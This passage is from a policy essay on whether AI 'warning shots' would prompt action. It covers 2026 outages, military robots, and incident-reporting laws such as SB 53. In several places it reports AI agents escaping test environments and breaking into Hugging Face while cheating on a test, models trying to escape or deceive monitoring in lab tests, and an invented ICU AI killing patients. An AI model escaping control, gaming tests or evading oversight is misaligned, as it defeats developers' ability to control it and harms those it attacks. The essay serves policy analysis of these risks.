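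- On 1 July 2026 a security firm described JadePuffer, an extortion operation that AI appeared to run from start to finish.

The essay suggests that the July attack on Hugging Face drew wide attention because companies with authority publicized it and stressed its importance. By contrast, small security firms published most of what is known about the Mexican attacks, and Anthropic described its Mythos model's early escape in a 244-page technical document. This probably explains part of the difference in attention. But Anthropic publicized the story of the Chinese group prominently too, and attention still faded. The July attack also differed in ways unrelated to presentation, since no human had directed it and two competitors soon reported similar failures.

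The people who proposed the eight criteria think the public would almost certainly connect AI with the next large attack on infrastructure, because hackers now use AI routinely. But routine use could make that connection less likely. If every attacker has AI, it explains little about any one attack, and people will blame the attacker or the victim's poor security. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could confirm at first whether AI had played a part. If a hostile state carried out a larger attack during a crisis, the public would direct most of its anger at that state.

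### The outages of November 2026

Several services that Americans rely on failed within six days in November 2026. Officials found no sign of an attack, so the outages were not a warning shot in the usual sense, but they show how people try to explain a vivid failure when AI is a suspected cause. The table combines accounts from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit* (2026).

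| Date | What failed | Explanation from the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and Teams, worldwide | a software bug from July, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | flight departures across the United States | a flood of data that overwhelmed old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | a software bug |
| 16 November | some United Airlines departures | a "technology issue" |
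| 17 November | a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | trouble during routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | an internal update |

The nationwide halt to flights was only the second since September 11, so many people suspected an attack. On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that the failures were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*). Some people were not reassured. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) describes shoppers stocking up on essentials and rumours of a coming blackout.

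Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, gave a different explanation on television. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. He was repeating a theory from a technology industry contact he would not name, who thought programs able to write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. In the same interview he called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, shared the contact's suspicion and doubted that the companies were being candid.

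A third explanation won more support. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that organisations are hurrying to install patches to fix them, and a hurried patch can break something else. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked bad patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. By 24 November, American officials were attributing the outages to the effort to fix vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

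Patching explains some of these failures better than others. Microsoft blamed a bug that dated from July. The Federal Aviation Administration traced the flood of data to two possible sites, one in Arkansas, where a contractor had been installing a new router. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted that neither the agency nor the NSA had blamed security updates prompted by AI. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that AI contributed to some of the outages by finding flaws faster than people could safely repair them.

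Even where AI did contribute, it is hard to say who was responsible. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. If a hurried repair takes a bank offline, the cause could be the model that found the flaw, the engineer who approved the patch, the manager who set the deadline or the old software. One of Forlini's interviewees called such an outage a failure of implementation, while another compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse.

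No independent body was in a position to investigate. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the federal Cyber Safety Review Board used to examine major incidents and publish its findings, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 and had not replaced them. Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage, and the aviation agency investigated alongside the contractor that had been working on its network.

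Some campaigners for a pause in AI development have imagined a much worse version of this confusion, in which an AI system that manages machines in intensive care units decides that some patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people already believe a different explanation. The example is invented, but in November officials and companies offered explanations of this kind within hours, and the public could not have told if one of them had been wrong. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the same problem, adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may never agree on what happened.

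The outages also produced little hostility to AI development. Warner renewed his call for a bill that would require safety tests for advanced models and reports of serious incidents. But The Straits Times reported that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. Most organisations will probably conclude that they need better AI to test their patches, which would increase demand for it.

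### Military use

Military uses of AI are already common, so they easily meet the criterion of likelihood, but they meet the criterion of suddenness less well. In 2017, the US armed forces began developing Maven, a system that uses AI to sort through surveillance footage and identify targets. An estimated 80,000 people now use it. Its capabilities grew in small steps, and much of the work is secret. A military officer might be startled by what such a system can do, but the public would rarely see it.

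Robots would be easier to film. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and in April Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Neither caused much alarm abroad. Armed robots controlling a crowd in an American city would probably cause more alarm, but people might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer rather than the companies developing advanced AI.

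A backlash against military robots is the least likely outcome. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30 percent, and a public that sees machines replacing soldiers is likely to want more machines. If one country's new software let a single drone defeat ten of another's, the losing side would try to catch up. After Sputnik, likewise, only the US government was frightened, and it chose to speed up.

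### A system that acts against its developers

The people who proposed the criteria left it to others to apply them to an AI system that escapes human control. Evidence from 2026 makes a provisional rating possible. The July attack was sudden, and attribution was clear within days because OpenAI could match its records with Hugging Face's. The discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a stronger warning, in which a model clearly takes steps to defeat security measures in a way that only a wish to escape could explain. It describes catching a model in the act as unlikely, but as an adequate warning if it happened. OpenAI's agents defeated security measures, but they were trying to cheat on a test, which leaves room for a more reassuring interpretation.

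A failed attempt is also easy to laugh at. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by a campaigner for an AI pause, quotes the writer Gwern's argument that any near miss will by definition look amateurish, since a competent attempt would have succeeded. He compared a near miss to a small child coldly threatening to kill an adult. People can respond to a near miss with alarm or by concluding that "nothing bad happened, so the danger is overblown".

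Yudkowsky and Soares expect such reactions to weaken with repetition. AI systems had already tried to escape in laboratory tests before 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". In their view, it will not be news when AI systems try a little harder, and it will be too late when an attempt works. Psychological experiments on climate data give some support to the idea that people adjust to gradual change. Participants who saw whether a lake had frozen each winter thought climate change had a greater impact than participants who saw the same trend as a temperature curve.

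The response to the July attack is partial evidence against the prediction that people would shrug off such incidents. State lawyers sued, members of Congress introduced bills, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development. But dozens of similar incidents had become public by the autumn, and it is too early to tell whether the next one will get as much attention.

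The table gives rough ratings for the four scenarios, and others would rate some of them differently.

| Criterion | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure | Military use | System acting against its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | uncertain | yes | yes | yes |
| Timely | partly | yes | yes | uncertain |
| Visceral | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Sudden | partly | partly | no | yes |
| Unexpected | partly | no | partly | partly |
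| Attribution | uncertain | partly | partly | yes |
| Backlash | no | partly | no | partly |
| Response available | partly | partly | no | partly |

No scenario is clearly both visceral and traceable to AI. A pandemic could kill millions without anyone proving that AI had helped. Developers can usually trace what their own escaped models did, but those models have so far done little harm. By contrast, the teenagers' deaths were both visceral and fairly easy to trace, and California legislated within a year.

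### Whether anyone should expect a warning shot

People who worry about superintelligence disagree about how much to rely on such events. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clear warning may never come, mainly because an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker system, and governments might respond by regulating weak systems. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out that a minor disaster could provoke a useful overreaction, a ban on superintelligence, but only if enough officials already wanted one. Similarly, the United States invaded Iraq after September 11 because some officials already wanted to, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

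Others think that early failures are likely. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that expects its successor to have different aims might act before it is ready. Abilities are also uneven, so a system that is excellent at hacking may be poor at judging whether its plan will work, and could attempt something it cannot finish. Slow or stalled progress would leave more time for such attempts. The disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 support this view, at least about whether failures happen, but they provide less evidence about whether governments will respond well.

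The two sides are partly using different definitions. One researcher in favour of a halt counted only an event about as sudden as the September 11 attacks, at least a tenth as deadly (roughly 300 deaths), and widely blamed on AI. He put the chance of such an event ever happening at about 12 percent, but stressed that he had little confidence in the number. Another researcher set a lower bar and expected AI systems to embezzle money and threaten their users often enough to convince most people that there was a serious problem. The July attack would meet the second definition but fall far short of the first.

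In one forecasting study, participants who were already worried about AI said they would be less worried about extinction if a series of escalating disasters killed many people first. This is reasonable because the disasters would give people a chance to react and would be evidence that AI systems fail visibly before they become capable of causing worse harm.

Some campaigners argue that governments could act on AI before anyone dies. A single AI failure could kill politicians along with everyone else, they say, so leaders who understood the danger would treat it like the threat of war. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and after 1945 both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But understanding the danger evidently didn't lead them to act on it for 17 years. They could not agree on terms in 1946, and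 they signed their first bilateral arms control agreement only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. COVID-19 later put two heads of government in hospital, but neither country went on to lead an effort against the next pandemic.

A further objection is that waiting for a warning shot can become circular. Gwern's example is the Cold War's near misses. When people cite them as reasons for concern, sceptics reply that the danger must have been small because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, and that only a real warning shot would change their minds. By that standard, an event short of catastrophe never counts. The missile crisis was a near miss that did change policy within ten months, but the minds it changed were those of the two men who could have ordered the attacks. Legislators who read about an escaped model in a company's report have less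 reason to feel that they narrowly avoided disaster.

Campaigners also dislike hoping for a disaster, because it means wishing for deaths and can excuse people from the slower work of persuasion. Most agree, however, that persuasion and preparing for a crisis are nearly the same work. People recognise an event as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean, and officials need a proposal in hand. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls for systems that bring important incidents to decision-makers' attention. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and explaining them to policymakers.

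The available AI proposals are still less developed than the oil spill bill was in 1989. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from people who consider nearly every other course unacceptably dangerous, recommends that the United States build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and prepare for international agreements. Its advice covers capabilities and research questions, and governments would need years to turn it into a draft treaty.

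### Reporting rules and the July attack

OpenAI chose to announce its part in the July attack. Rules that require companies to report incidents would make disclosure of the next one depend less on such a choice. These rules also create a dated record that investigators can use later, let officials notice when several companies have had the same problem, and protect a company that reports from looking worse than competitors that say nothing.

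| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | large developers, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | large developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | suppliers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

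SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running, KQED explained. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the test exception did not apply because OpenAI had been testing for hacking rather than escape, but the company would still have a good case that it did not have to report the attack to the state.

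These limits were partly a political choice. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, and he signed SB 53 only after legislators softened it in response to industry opposition. The exemption for tests has the same practical purpose as the one in the federal Kill Switch bill, but an exemption that ended when a model left its test environment would protect honest testing just as well.

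The EU's rules came closer to covering the attack. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. But the AI Act's duties apply only to models on the European market, and the unreleased model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already widely available, also took part, so OpenAI may have owed the AI Office a report on that model's role. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not fine suppliers of general-purpose models until August 2026, the month after the attack.

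Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference to what people learned in July. OpenAI told the public a day after it identified its agents as the intruders, well within even New York's 72-hour deadline. Reports of the earlier signs would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to report every escape from a test environment within 15 days, it would have had to report the one its staff noticed in late May by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

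A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not help with incidents that nobody has discovered. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only when OpenAI's announcement led it to check its records. A reporting law would therefore need to make companies search their records regularly, or let outside auditors do it.

A report also has to reach someone who will use it, as the NRC's neglect of the warning from Davis-Besse showed. SB 53 requires companies to notify a state office, not the public. California makes companies that suffer a data breach tell the people affected, but there was no equivalent rule for a company whose AI system had broken into someone else's computers.

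It is also easier to find out what a model did than why it did it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to a probable wiring fault and redesigned the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, because they cannot examine its workings in the same detail. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack and learn that the agents had been looking for answers to a test. That was enough to make the test environment more secure, but not to ensure that later models wouldn't try to leave it.
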